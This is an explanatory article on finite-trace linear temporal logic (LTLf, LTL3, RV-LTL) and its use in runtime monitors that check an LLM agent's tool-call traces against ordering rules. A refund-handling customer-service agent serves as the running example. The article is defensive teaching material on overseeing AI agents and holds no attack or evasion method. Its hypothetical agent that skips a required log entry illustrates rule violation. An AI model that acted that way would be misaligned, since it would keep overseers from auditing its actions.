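# Finite-trace temporal logic for monitoring AI agents at runtime

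## What is a temporal rule, and what does a monitor of an agent see?

A temporal rule is a requirement on the order in which events happen, such as "no refund before approval" or "a confirmation must follow every refund". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for writing such rules. Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) proposed it for reasoning about computer programs. Researchers now also apply it to LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, for example to query a database, make a payment or send an email.

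The order of an agent's actions matters. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of authentication, which has to come before access to data. A model can write a plan that reads well but gets that order wrong. A check on single calls may miss the fault, because the call that fetches the data can be proper by itself and wrong only because no authentication came before it.

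### The agent's session as a trace

An agent is built around a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model sends it a prompt, and the model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the reply is a request, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model replies with a message, which ends the turn. A turn may include hundreds of tool calls.

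The model's reasoning between tool calls affects outside systems only when a tool runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore places its monitor at the interface through which the calls pass. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does much the same, and records each step as the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the step number. The sequence of these records is called a trace. While the agent is still working, only the first part of the trace exists, and this part is called a prefix.

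What a rule requires depends on which events get a position in the trace. Xiao and colleagues give one position to each action of the agent. They record a tool's result as part of the call and give no position to a new message from the user. If results had their own positions, the event directly after a refund would normally be the refund's result, and an agent could hardly keep a rule that requires a log entry in the next position. Xiao and colleagues also count messages to the customer as actions, while Elkoussy and Perez's trace holds only tool calls. So if an agent pays a refund, writes to the customer and then makes its log entry, the entry is on time in Elkoussy and Perez's trace but one position late in Xiao and colleagues' trace.

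The logic works on atomic propositions rather than raw records. An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one position, such as that this event is a refund, that this search had the argument "foo", or that the caller holds a certain permission. Formally, each position of a trace is the set of atomic propositions true there. With the five propositions lookup, approve, refund, confirm and log, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets, but only five can occur if every event is of exactly one kind.

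In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use the term "labeling function" for whatever decides which propositions hold. The function can recognize a refund from the tool's name alone. Deciding whether the agent greeted the customer warmly takes interpretation, and they use a language model for that. A proposition about a tool's result has no value until the tool returns, so a monitor that must judge a call before it runs can't use propositions about that call's result.

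### Formulas and their truth conditions

Pnueli's 1977 logic had two temporal operators, F for "eventually" and G for "always from now on". Two more have their roots in philosophical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* traces X, "next", to a mention by Arthur Prior in 1967, and U, "until", to Hans Kamp's dissertation of 1968. Until entered the logic of programs with *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980), because questions of fairness between competing users called for it. Manna and Pnueli (1983), in *Proving Precedence Properties*, have a typical example. If user A has requested a resource and user B has not yet done so, then B should not get the resource until A has had it:

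(request_A ∧ ¬request_B ∧ ¬grant_B) → (¬grant_B U grant_A)

Until requires that A eventually gets the resource. The weak until, W, which Manna and Pnueli call "unless", drops this requirement.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) gives the standard truth conditions. Let a₀a₁a₂… be an infinite trace, where aᵢ is the set of atomic propositions true at position i. Let p be an atomic proposition, and let φ and ψ be formulas.

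| Formula | In words | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| p | p holds now | p belongs to aᵢ |
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some k ≥ i |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every k ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ, and ψ does come | ψ is true at some k ≥ i, and φ is true at every l with i ≤ l < k |
| φ W ψ | φ until ψ, if ψ ever comes | φ U ψ is true at i, or G φ is true at i |

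The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) work at each position as they do in ordinary logic. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. X and U are enough to define the other temporal operators. F φ is short for "true U φ", G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, and the last row of the table defines W using U and G.

The future includes the present here. Since k may equal i, F refund is true at the position of the refund. Pnueli chose this reading and computer scientists have mostly kept it, whereas philosophers tend to exclude the present from the future.

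The condition for X also relies on the trace having no end. In an endless trace, every position has exactly one successor, so "the next event is not a log entry" and "it is not the case that the next event is a log entry" mean the same. The last position of a finished run has no successor, so the two statements are not equivalent there.

### Three rules for one session

A customer-service agent has looked up an order, obtained approval for a refund, paid the refund and then looked up something else. Its session so far is lookup, approve, refund, lookup. Counting from 0, the approval is at position 1 and the refund at position 2. The company has three rules for the agent.

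The approval rule is (¬refund) W approve. It forbids any refund before an approval, and if no approval ever comes, it forbids refunds altogether. The rule uses the weak operator W because U would require an approval in every session, so the agent would violate the rule when a customer only wanted a delivery date. Alamdari and colleagues list a customer-service rule of the same shape, which bars the agent from shipping a product before the customer's payment has gone through. A single approval permits any number of refunds, so a company that wants a fresh approval for each refund has to write a different formula.

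The confirmation rule, G(refund → F confirm), requires that after every refund the agent send a confirmation at some later point. It sets no deadline. Alamdari and colleagues make the same point about a rule that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice, which the agent obeys whether it pays at once or months later. The confirmation rule also doesn't require a separate confirmation for each refund, so one confirmation after three refunds satisfies it for all three. The pattern is as old as the logic itself. Pnueli includes G(p → F q) among his first examples, and his model case is an operating system that must eventually grant every request.

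The logging rule, G(refund → X log), sets a deadline by requiring the very next event after a refund to be a log entry. An agent that looks up another order before logging the refund breaks the rule, even if its log is complete by the end of the day.

The four events decide two of these rules, whatever the agent does next. The approval rule holds because approve is true at position 1 and refund is false at position 0, the only earlier position. The logging rule fails because position 3 holds a lookup instead of a log entry. The confirmation rule is still undecided because it depends on an event that has not happened and may never happen.

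### Monitoring, model checking and testing

A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports whether the trace satisfies a rule. In the usual practice, which Bauer and colleagues call runtime verification, an engineer writes the rule as a formula, a generator translates the formula into a monitor, and the monitor checks actual executions of the system. Mathematically, this is the word problem of deciding whether a given trace belongs to the set of traces that the formula allows.

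In offline monitoring, the system logs its events and the monitor inspects them afterwards. This adds little to the system's workload, since logging is the only extra task during the run, according to *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017). Online monitoring checks the run as it happens, which slows the system somewhat but may produce a verdict in time to act on it. Elkoussy and Perez use one set of rules both to score completed traces offline and to check an agent's proposed tool calls online. For the online check, they append the proposed call to the trace so far and let it run only if it does not definitely break any of the rules that a prefix can decide.

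A model checker takes a complete model of a system and examines every run the model allows, so a positive answer also covers runs that nobody has observed. For LTL, checking all runs takes far more computation than checking one, and the model can have more states than any computer can explore. LLM agents present a more basic obstacle. Alamdari and colleagues point out that many companies use the LLM as a black box, with no access to its code or weights. Those companies therefore have no complete model to give the checker. A monitor needs only the events, but its verdict applies only to the run it has read.

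A monitor also cannot use a helpful argument from model checking, that an infinite run of a system with finitely many states must return to an earlier state and can repeat the same loop forever from there. Bauer and colleagues warn against applying this reasoning to observed events, because they usually show only part of the system's state. In the session above, the agent makes two lookups but pays out money between them, so the repeated lookup does not mean that the system has returned to its earlier state.

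Testing is closer to monitoring, because both examine a limited number of runs and can miss faults in the rest. In an ordinary test, the tester fixes the inputs and expected outputs beforehand, which suits an agent poorly if it can reach an acceptable result through many different sequences of calls. In what Bauer and colleagues call oracle-based testing, the tester supplies only the inputs and attaches an oracle, a program that checks the system's behavior as it runs and is in effect a monitor. The remaining differences are of emphasis. Testers usually write the oracle directly instead of generating it from a formula, and they try to find inputs that exercise the system thoroughly, whereas runtime verification checks whatever runs occur.

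### Has the agent broken the confirmation rule?

The agent has paid a refund at position 2 and has not sent a confirmation. By the truth condition for F, the rule requires a position k ≥ 2 at which confirm is true. It is false at positions 2 and 3, and position 4 does not exist yet. The agent will have kept the rule if the fifth event is a confirmation and no further refund follows, but will have broken it if the trace continues forever without a confirmation. The definition applies only to infinite traces, so it does not determine whether these four events satisfy the rule.

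This was not a pressing problem for Pnueli, because he wanted to cover systems that run continuously, for which halting is abnormal. Some programs do halt, and for those Manna and Pnueli made the trace infinite by repeating the last state forever. If we extend the refund session this way, the agent keeps performing lookups forever and never confirms, so the rule is broken. But that treats the session as finished. Repetition also fits states better than events. A halted program can stay in its final state indefinitely, but repeating the last event of a session that ended with a refund would mean paying the refund again and again.

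Xiao and colleagues make the verdict on rules of this form depend on whether the session has ended. A refund without a confirmation leaves the rule open while the session lasts and violates it if the session ends without one. The monitor must therefore detect when a session has ended, which the trace may not show. A turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, but the user can reply, and Bolin explains that the prompt for the new turn then includes the earlier messages and tool calls. A log on disk doesn't guarantee that the session has ended either, because an operator can send it to an offline monitor before the system has stopped. The same four events violate the rule if the session closed after the second lookup, but if the customer is still in the chat, the agent has time to send the required confirmation.

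## How is a formula evaluated on a run that has ended?

Suppose the customer in the refund session closes the chat after the second lookup. The trace lookup, approve, refund, lookup is then complete, and the missing confirmation can no longer occur. LTLf, which evaluates LTL formulas over finite traces, gives a definite verdict. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) introduced the name LTLf and the truth conditions that later papers on the logic share.

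Let a₀a₁…aₙ be a finite trace with at least one position, so that n is its last position and n + 1 its length.

| Formula | True at position i when |
|---|---|
| p | p belongs to aᵢ |
| ¬φ | φ is not true at i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at i |
| Xˢ φ | i < n, and φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some k with i ≤ k ≤ n, and φ is true at every l with i ≤ l < k |

The sign Xˢ for "next", where s stands for "strong", comes from *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025), a library for computer-checked proofs in temporal logic. The only additions to the conditions for infinite traces are the bounds i < n and k ≤ n. F, G and W are still abbreviations, so F φ now requires φ at some position from i through n, and G φ requires it at every such position.

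Because nothing lies beyond position n, a program can compute the truth values backwards from the end. At the last position, F φ and G φ both have the value of φ, φ U ψ has the value of ψ, and φ W ψ has the value of φ ∨ ψ. At every earlier position, the program needs only the event there and the values one position to the right. For the confirmation rule, the computation runs from right to left through this table:

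| | 0: lookup | 1: approve | 2: refund | 3: lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F confirm | false | false | false | false |
| refund → F confirm | true | true | false | true |
| G(refund → F confirm) | false | false | false | true |

The value at position 0 is false, so the agent broke the rule. If the agent had sent a confirmation as a fifth event, F confirm would be true at all five positions and the rule would hold.

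### Older than its name

Temporal logic allowed finite traces from early on. According to Campbell and Greenberg (2021), in *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic*, the systems in Pnueli's 1977 paper could already be finite or infinite, and Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck allowed both more explicitly in 1985. De Giacomo and Vardi took their definition from work published between 1999 and 2010 on planning, business processes and the classification of temporal properties. A plan is a finite list of actions and a business process eventually finishes, so researchers in those fields had good reason to use finite traces instead of infinite ones.

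Campbell and Greenberg write that for nearly thirty years after Pnueli's paper, the prevailing view was that proofs about infinite traces also held for finite ones. Baier and McIlraith were the first to observe that some formulas are valid only on infinite traces.

LTLf assumes that the trace is the whole run. When a trace stops because someone reset the hardware or ended a simulation early, *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, by Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, calls it a truncated path. Truncated paths raise separate questions.

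### Strong and weak next

At the last position, Xˢ φ is false for every φ, even for a tautology. Weak next, Xʷ, has the opposite default. Xʷ φ is true at i if i = n or if φ is true at i + 1. Each operator is the dual of the other:

Xʷ φ ≡ ¬Xˢ ¬φ

At the last position, Xˢ ¬φ is false, so its negation is true, as weak next requires. At any earlier position i, ¬Xˢ ¬φ means that φ holds at i + 1.

The two operators also give a formula for the end of the trace. De Giacomo and Vardi define "last" as ¬Xˢ true ("there is no next position"), which by duality equals Xʷ false. It is true only at position n of a finite trace, and never on an infinite trace.

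Several familiar laws of LTL fail at the final event of a session, including the equivalence of ¬X φ and X ¬φ. At that event, ¬Xˢ log is true because no log entry comes next, while Xˢ ¬log is false because nothing comes next. In the corrected law, negation turns each next operator into the other. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) states this for weak next as ¬Xʷ φ ≡ Xˢ ¬φ. Likewise, ¬Xˢ φ ≡ Xʷ ¬φ.

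On infinite traces, X(φ → ψ) is equivalent to X φ → X ψ. On finite traces, the equivalence still holds for weak next, but for strong next only the left-to-right implication holds. At the last position, Xˢ φ is false, so Xˢ φ → Xˢ ψ is true, but Xˢ(φ → ψ) is false. With weak next, as on infinite traces, if φ is valid then so is "next φ". This fails for strong next because Xˢ true is false at the last position. Both operators distribute over conjunction and disjunction.

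The laws that matter most to a programmer are those that unfold an operator into a condition on the present and a condition on the next position:

F φ ≡ φ ∨ Xˢ F φ

G φ ≡ φ ∧ Xʷ G φ

G must unfold with weak next and F with strong next. If G used strong next, every position would need a successor, so no finite trace could satisfy a formula of the form G φ. If F used weak next, F φ would be true at the last position by default, and therefore at every earlier position, so an agent could never break the confirmation rule. Until uses strong next, like F, and weak until uses weak next, like G.

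Campbell and Greenberg adapted a standard axiom system for infinite-trace LTL to finite traces with few changes. They replaced ordinary next with weak next throughout and added two axioms, F last ("the trace ends eventually") and last → ¬Xˢ φ ("at the end there is no next position"). Every valid formula of LTLf can be derived from the resulting system.

### The logging rule at the end of a session

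Whether the completed trace lookup, approve, refund satisfies the logging rule G(refund → X log) depends on whether X is strong or weak next. At positions 0 and 1 there is no refund, so the implication is true. The refund is at position 2, the last position, where Xˢ log is false and Xʷ log is true. The agent has therefore broken the rule under strong next but kept it under weak next.

A company that wants a record of every refund needs strong next, because under weak next an agent can avoid logging a refund by making it the last thing it does. Prohibitions need weak next instead. Suppose the company forbids two refunds in a row and writes G(refund → X ¬refund). Weak next gives exactly this ban, but strong next also requires the agent to do something after each refund, so the same three-event session violates the formula although it contains only one refund.

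This mistake appears in published work. DECLARE, a language for business processes, has a catalogue of ready-made rules, which its designers adapted from patterns for infinite traces. One rule is meant to stop task b from running directly after task a, and it uses the formula X ¬b with strong next. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali point out in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* that on a finite trace the rule also prevents a from being the final task. This effect was missing from every informal description of the rule in the DECLARE papers. They fix the rule by using weak next instead.

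Even specialists slip here. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, gave questions about LTL and LTLf to two classes of university students and to researchers connected with a symposium on finite-trace logics. In one question, people had to describe the following formula about a red light in words:

G(red → Xˢ(¬red ∧ Xˢ red))

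In seven answers, from all three groups, the researchers missed that no finite trace containing a red light can satisfy the formula. Each red light requires another one two positions later, so the last red light always breaks the rule. When asked to write formulas, the researchers got about a third wrong. The tasks involved only three colored lights, though the researchers had just fifteen minutes and some may have rushed.

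### One letter, two meanings

Papers and tools disagree about whether a bare X means strong next or weak next. Greenman and colleagues use X for strong next and mark weak next with a subscript. *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (Favorito, 2020), a draft standard meant to let tools exchange formulas, uses X for weak next and X[!] for strong next. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (Jacobs, Pérez and Schlehuber-Caissier, 2023) follows the same convention in an input format for programs that generate controllers from formulas.

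The circle symbols for the next operators also vary between papers. De Giacomo and Vardi write strong next as an empty circle, and Campbell and Greenberg add a filled circle for weak next. Campbell and Greenberg warn in a footnote that Grigore Roşu, who gave the first complete axiom system for LTLf, uses the two circles the other way round.

A rule copied from one convention into the other still parses, so the tool reports no error. If someone takes G(refund → X log) from a paper where X is strong and pastes it into a tool where X is weak, the tool will accept sessions that end with an unlogged refund. Copying in the other direction produces false alarms. Evaluating X true on a trace with a single event shows which convention a tool uses. The result is false if X is strong and true if it is weak. For a tool that only checks whether formulas are satisfiable, X false can be used instead. *LTLf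 Satisfiability Checking* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) notes that this formula is unsatisfiable with strong next and satisfiable with weak next.

### "Again and again" on a finite trace

On an infinite trace, GF a means that a is true infinitely often, and FG a means that from some position on a is always true. GF a is weaker. A trace on which a alternates forever between true and false satisfies GF a but not FG a. On a finite trace, both formulas mean only that a is true at the last position.

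For GF a, the definition requires that for every i ≤ n there is some k with i ≤ k ≤ n at which a is true. When i = n, the only available k is n itself, so a must be true at n. Conversely, if a is true at n, then k = n meets the requirement for every i.

FG a is true exactly when a is true at every position from some i ≤ n through n. That stretch always includes n, so again a must be true at n. Conversely, if a is true at n, then i = n meets the condition.

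Both formulas are therefore equivalent to F(last ∧ a). The alternating infinite trace satisfies GF a ∧ GF ¬a, but no finite trace does, because a would have to be both true and false at position n.

A company might write GF check_stock to require its agent to check the stock regularly during a session. On a completed session, the formula holds if the agent checks only once, at the end, but fails if the agent checks after every order and then says goodbye. To require regular checks, the company needs a rule with a trigger or a deadline, such as a check after each order. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that placing "always" and "eventually" directly next to each other is pointless in LTLf. The combination is still useful with a condition in between, as in the confirmation rule G(refund → F confirm).

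Combinations of such rules can still collapse. De Giacomo and colleagues give an example that carries over to the refund agent. Suppose the company adds two rules, that a confirmation must follow every log entry and that a log entry must follow every confirmation:

G(log → F confirm) ∧ G(confirm → F log)

An agent that ran forever could alternate between log entries and confirmations. In a finite session with one kind of event per position, the last log entry or confirmation is never followed by the required event of the other kind. The agent can therefore obey both rules only by never logging or confirming anything. Since the confirmation rule requires a confirmation after each refund, the agent can never pay a refund either.

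### Borrowing the tools for infinite traces

Many programs for LTL accept only infinite traces, so people have long padded finite ones. Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, study Manna and Pnueli's method of repeating the last state forever. This method preserves every equivalence law of standard LTL, since the padded trace is an ordinary infinite trace. For propositions that describe actions, such as tool calls, De Giacomo and colleagues find it more natural to add a special "end" event that repeats forever, with all other propositions false.

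A formula is called insensitive to infiniteness if it has the same truth value on every finite trace and on its padded version. The approval and confirmation rules have this property, as does the logging rule with strong next, so an ordinary LTL tool can handle them unchanged. If the session ends with a refund, the next event in the padded trace is "end", which is not a log entry, so the logging rule with strong next is violated on both the finite and the padded trace. With weak next, the finite trace satisfies the rule but the padded trace still violates it. Getting the weak reading from an LTL tool requires writing the rule as G(refund → X(log ∨ end)).

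G lookup is also sensitive. A session containing only lookups satisfies it, but the padded version does not, because "end" is not a lookup. De Giacomo and colleagues show that a formula can be tested for sensitivity by checking whether a certain LTL formula is valid, which existing software can do. They tested the DECLARE catalogue with the model checker NuSMV and found that only the faulty pattern described above was sensitive.

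### Which rules LTLf can express

LTLf has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over finite traces. In that logic one makes statements about positions with "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃), can compare positions by their order, and can state which propositions are true at them. The confirmation rule becomes

∀x (refund(x) → ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ confirm(y)))

The translation also shows how the two next operators differ. Xˢ log at x becomes "there is a position directly after x, and it holds a log entry". Xʷ log at x becomes "every position directly after x holds a log entry", which is trivially true when x is the last position.

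LTLf can express most rules about the order of events, as well as fixed limits such as "at most three refunds". It cannot express rules that require counting in cycles. De Giacomo and Vardi's simplest example is the property that a trace has even length. A company would run into the same limit if it required a supervisor to review every second refund and let supervisors review others too. Whether a refund may go unreviewed then depends on whether the number of refunds before it is even or odd, and no LTLf formula can track that over sessions of unlimited length.

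Their second logic, linear dynamic logic over finite traces (LDLf), removes the limit by building regular expressions into formulas. In a regular expression, a semicolon means "followed by" and a star means "repeated any number of times, including zero". The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trace that starts at the current position and matches ρ leads to a position where φ is true. The formula [ρ]φ requires φ to be true at every position that such a stretch leads to. Strong next is the special case ⟨true⟩φ, and weak next is the special case [true]φ.

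To write the review rule, let r stand for (¬refund)\*; refund, which is a stretch that runs up to and includes the next refund. The rule is then

[r; (r; r)\*; (¬refund)\*](refund → reviewed)

The expression in square brackets matches any stretch that begins at the start of the session and contains an odd number of refunds. If the next event is another refund, it is an even-numbered one and must carry the proposition "reviewed".

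LDLf can define every property that a regular expression can define or, equivalently, that a finite automaton can recognize. It is as expressive as monadic second-order logic, which extends first-order logic with statements about sets of positions. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2025) presents an equally expressive variant that places automata directly in the formulas, which may suit people who would rather draw a state diagram than write a regular expression. For a typical list of permissions and deadlines, LTLf is usually enough and much easier to read.

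### Checking the rules against each other

The backward computation evaluates a formula on a single completed trace in a number of steps roughly proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula. Deciding whether some finite trace satisfies a formula, known as the satisfiability problem, is much harder. Rule writers need to solve it to check whether a set of rules contradicts itself. They can also use it to find redundant rules, since rule A makes rule B superfluous exactly when A ∧ ¬B is unsatisfiable.

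Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and LDLf, as it is for LTL. A program can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. De Giacomo and Vardi prove the hardness for LTLf by translating planning problems into formulas that are satisfiable exactly when a plan exists. Checking a rulebook for contradictions can therefore be as hard as finding a plan.

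In practice, formulas are often far from the worst case. *The Complexity of LTL on Finite Traces* (Fionda and Greco) identifies restricted sets of operators for which the problem becomes NP-complete or solvable in polynomial time. *SAT-based Explicit LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (Li, Rozier and colleagues, 2018) presents a solver that explores possible traces step by step and records which combinations of requirements cannot lead to an acceptable end. In an example with 32 possible states, it constructed only three. Across the paper's benchmarks, it was about four times as fast as the next best method.

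A rulebook can pass a satisfiability check and still be useless. The rules that require a confirmation after each log entry and a log entry after each confirmation pass this check, for example, because a session with neither event satisfies them. The writer should also check the rules together with F refund. If that combination is unsatisfiable, the agent can comply only by never paying a refund.

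### Sessions without events

The truth conditions assume that the trace has a position 0. If the customer leaves before the agent has done anything, the trace of tool calls is empty, and the conditions assign the formula no truth value. Vin and Miller exclude empty traces so that every proposition has a truth value. Campbell and Greenberg exclude them because in their setting every formula would trivially hold on an empty trace. Jacobs and colleagues instead always reject the empty trace in their format.

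Favorito's grammar accommodates logics that allow empty traces, so it distinguishes "tt", which is always true, from "true", which requires an event. It also has a keyword "end", equivalent to G(false), which only an empty trace can satisfy because the formula is false wherever an event exists.

Neither blanket convention suits all rules. An agent that has done nothing has not paid an unapproved refund, but it has also not greeted the customer, which the company may require. The simplest fix is to record the start of the session as a separate event. Every trace then has at least one position, and the ordinary truth conditions give the expected verdicts. If a session contains only the start event, the approval rule holds and F greet fails.

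## What can a monitor conclude while the run continues?

Suppose the customer stays in the chat after the second lookup. Under LTLf, the four events so far violate the confirmation rule, but the agent may still send the confirmation. While the session is open, a useful verdict has to depend on possible continuations as well as past events.

### Good prefixes, bad prefixes and LTL3

In 2001 Kupferman and Vardi introduced the terms "good prefix" and "bad prefix". A prefix is good for a formula if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, and bad if none does. For the approval rule, "lookup, approve" is good and "lookup, refund" is bad. A single lookup is neither, because an approval or a refund may come next.

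Bauer and colleagues used this classification to define LTL3, a three-valued semantics for ordinary LTL formulas. The verdict is "true" on a good prefix, "false" on a bad prefix and "inconclusive" on any other. Every continuation of a good prefix is also good, and likewise for bad prefixes, so a "true" or "false" verdict never changes. The monitor gives each of these verdicts at the earliest event that justifies it.

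Bauer and colleagues use an example from C++ to argue that a monitor with only two truth values misleads its users. A C++ program creates its static objects before its main function starts, in an order the language leaves open. A thread that starts during this phase may need a lock that does not exist yet. The rule ¬spawn U init therefore forbids starting a thread before initialization is complete. While neither event has occurred, a two-valued monitor must still return true or false. "False", which is the LTLf value, is a false alarm because nothing has gone wrong. "True" is also misleading because the monitor would return the same value after init, when no later event can break the rule.

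The approval rule has the second problem under LTLf. It evaluates to true both after the first lookup and after the approval, but after the lookup the agent can still break the rule by paying a refund.

### Why "or" has no truth table

In two-valued logic, the value of "φ or ψ" follows from the values of φ and ψ. This fails in LTL3, as two formulas show before the first event of a trace:

F a ∨ F ¬a

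F b ∨ F ¬c

All four parts are inconclusive at this point. The first formula is still true, because the first event will either have the property a or lack it. The second is inconclusive, because a trace on which c always holds and b never does would violate it. A truth table has only one entry for "inconclusive or inconclusive", so it must give the wrong verdict for one of the two formulas.

The problem persists during the session. Until the agent sends a confirmation, F confirm and G ¬confirm are both inconclusive, but F confirm ∨ G ¬confirm is true because G ¬confirm is the negation of F confirm.

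From examples like these, Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 has no inductive definition, meaning one that builds the meaning of a formula from the meanings of its parts. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows that this conclusion holds only if the meaning of a formula is a truth value. The paper instead assigns each formula two sets of traces. One contains all traces, finite or infinite, that are enough to establish the formula, and the other contains all traces that are enough to refute it. Every infinite trace is in exactly one of the sets, but a finite prefix may be in neither.

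The key notion is that of a definitive prefix. A finite prefix is definitive for a set of traces if the set contains all infinite continuations of the prefix. The sets for a compound formula then come from the sets for its parts:

- For ¬φ, the two sets of φ change places.
- For φ ∧ ψ, the establishing set is the intersection of the establishing sets of φ and ψ.
- For φ ∨ ψ, the establishing set is the union of the two establishing sets, together with every definitive prefix of that union.
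- For X φ, each set contains the traces that fall into the corresponding set of φ once their first event is removed. Repeating this step gives the sets for U.

The extra prefixes in the clause for "or" settle cases that the truth table could not. The establishing set of F a contains every trace with an event that has a, and that of F ¬a contains every trace with an event that lacks a. The empty prefix is in neither set. But every infinite trace is in at least one of them, so the empty prefix is definitive for their union, and F a ∨ F ¬a is true before the first event. For F b ∨ F ¬c, the union lacks the infinite traces on which c always holds and b never does, so the empty prefix is not definitive and the formula stays inconclusive. The truth table could not separate these two cases because the value "inconclusive" does not record which continuations satisfy a formula, as the sets do.

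Amjad and colleagues prove that their sets give the LTL3 verdict on every finite prefix, and that the infinite traces in the sets are exactly those that satisfy or violate the formula in ordinary LTL. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. On their view, LTL3 is another way to present LTL rather than a separate logic, and "inconclusive" means that a formula has no truth value yet. The sets are infinite, so the definition alone does not provide a program that computes verdicts.

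### Four maxims and a fourth truth value

Under LTL3, the verdict on the confirmation rule is always inconclusive, whether or not a customer is waiting for a confirmation. After any prefix, the agent could send confirmations forever, which satisfies the rule, or pay refunds forever, which violates it. Such rules are common in practice, and Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) wanted a more informative verdict for them. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, they began with four requirements, or maxims, for any logic meant for monitoring.

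Existential next allows a formula of the form X φ to be true only if there is a next event and φ is true there. The only exception is when φ is true on every infinite trace, because then the next event cannot make a difference.

Complementation by negation requires φ and ¬φ to have opposite truth values that differ from each other.

Impartiality allows the verdict "true" only if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, and "false" only if every infinite continuation violates it. Anticipation requires the converse, that the logic give each verdict as soon as its condition holds.

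| Maxim | LTLf | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential next | yes | yes | yes |
| Complementation by negation | yes | no | yes |
| Impartiality | no | yes | yes |
| Anticipation | no | yes | yes |

LTLf fails impartiality because it has only two truth values, so a formula is either true or false even when later events could change its value. It also fails anticipation on the formula Xˢ true, which is false at the last observed event even though every infinite continuation has a next event.

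LTL3 fails the complementation maxim because when the confirmation rule is inconclusive, its negation is too, so both have the same value. The first version of the paper, *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* from 2007, worded the maxim without requiring the two values to differ. LTL3 passed that version because "inconclusive" counts as its own opposite. LTL3 failed existential next there instead, on the ground that it does not distinguish strong next from weak next.

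A logic for monitoring needs at least four values to satisfy the maxims. Impartiality and anticipation together require it to return true and false in exactly the cases where LTL3 does. If a formula is inconclusive in LTL3, so is its negation, and neither can be true or false. Complementation still requires the two to have different values, so the logic needs two values besides true and false.

Bauer and colleagues call these values "presumably true" and "presumably false", and the resulting logic RV-LTL. RV-LTL gives the same verdict as LTL3 whenever that verdict is definite. When LTL3 is inconclusive, RV-LTL evaluates the formula by LTLf, as if the run had just ended, and puts "presumably" in front of the answer. An RV-LTL monitor can therefore run an LTL3 monitor and an LTLf monitor side by side and combine their outputs.

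The maxims don't determine which of the two presumptive values a formula gets. Bauer and colleagues relied on an intuition about requests and acknowledgments to choose between them. A rule that every request must be acknowledged should be presumably true if every request so far has been acknowledged, and presumably false if a request is still open. LTLf matches this intuition because F unfolds with strong next and G with weak next.

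Leucker's *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification* describes a simpler four-valued logic, FLTL4, that has no anticipation. At the last event, a formula that begins with strong next is presumably false and one that begins with weak next is presumably true, whatever follows the operator. In FLTL4, unlike in RV-LTL, the value of a compound formula follows from the values of its parts. But this makes Xˢ a ∨ Xˢ ¬a presumably false after any event, whereas RV-LTL gives "true" because the next event is bound to satisfy it.

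Two formulas that are equivalent in ordinary LTL always have the same verdict in LTL3, but not always in RV-LTL. For example, at the last event, ¬Xˢ log is presumably true and Xˢ ¬log is presumably false, although they are equivalent in LTL. A tool that uses the laws of LTL to simplify rules before it builds the monitor can therefore change the presumptive verdicts.

### Four verdicts for a run that will end

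In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues define four corresponding verdicts for LTLf. They assume the run will end, so they consider only finite continuations, including the empty one, in which nothing more happens.

A rule that holds on the prefix is permanently satisfied if it also holds on every finite continuation, and otherwise currently satisfied. A rule that fails on the prefix is permanently violated if it also fails on every finite continuation, and otherwise currently violated. (De Giacomo and colleagues write "temporary" rather than "current".) A current verdict is the one that would apply if the run stopped at this event, not a prediction of the final verdict.

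These four verdicts satisfy all of the maxims, including the two that LTLf failed, if "continuation" means finite continuation. A verdict is permanent exactly when all continuations agree on it. Negating a formula swaps satisfied and violated. A formula that begins with strong next is never permanently satisfied at the last event, because the run may stop there.

Few rules go through all four verdicts. According to *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014), most of the ready-made rules in the DECLARE catalogue do not. A formula that does, adapted from an example by Bauer and colleagues, is

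((lookup ∨ confirm) U approve) ∨ G lookup

In this example, the formula allows the agent only to look up orders and send confirmations until an approval arrives, and it requires an eventual approval if the agent does anything other than lookups. The formula is currently satisfied after a lookup and currently violated after a lookup and a confirmation. It becomes permanently satisfied if an approval comes next and permanently violated if a refund does.

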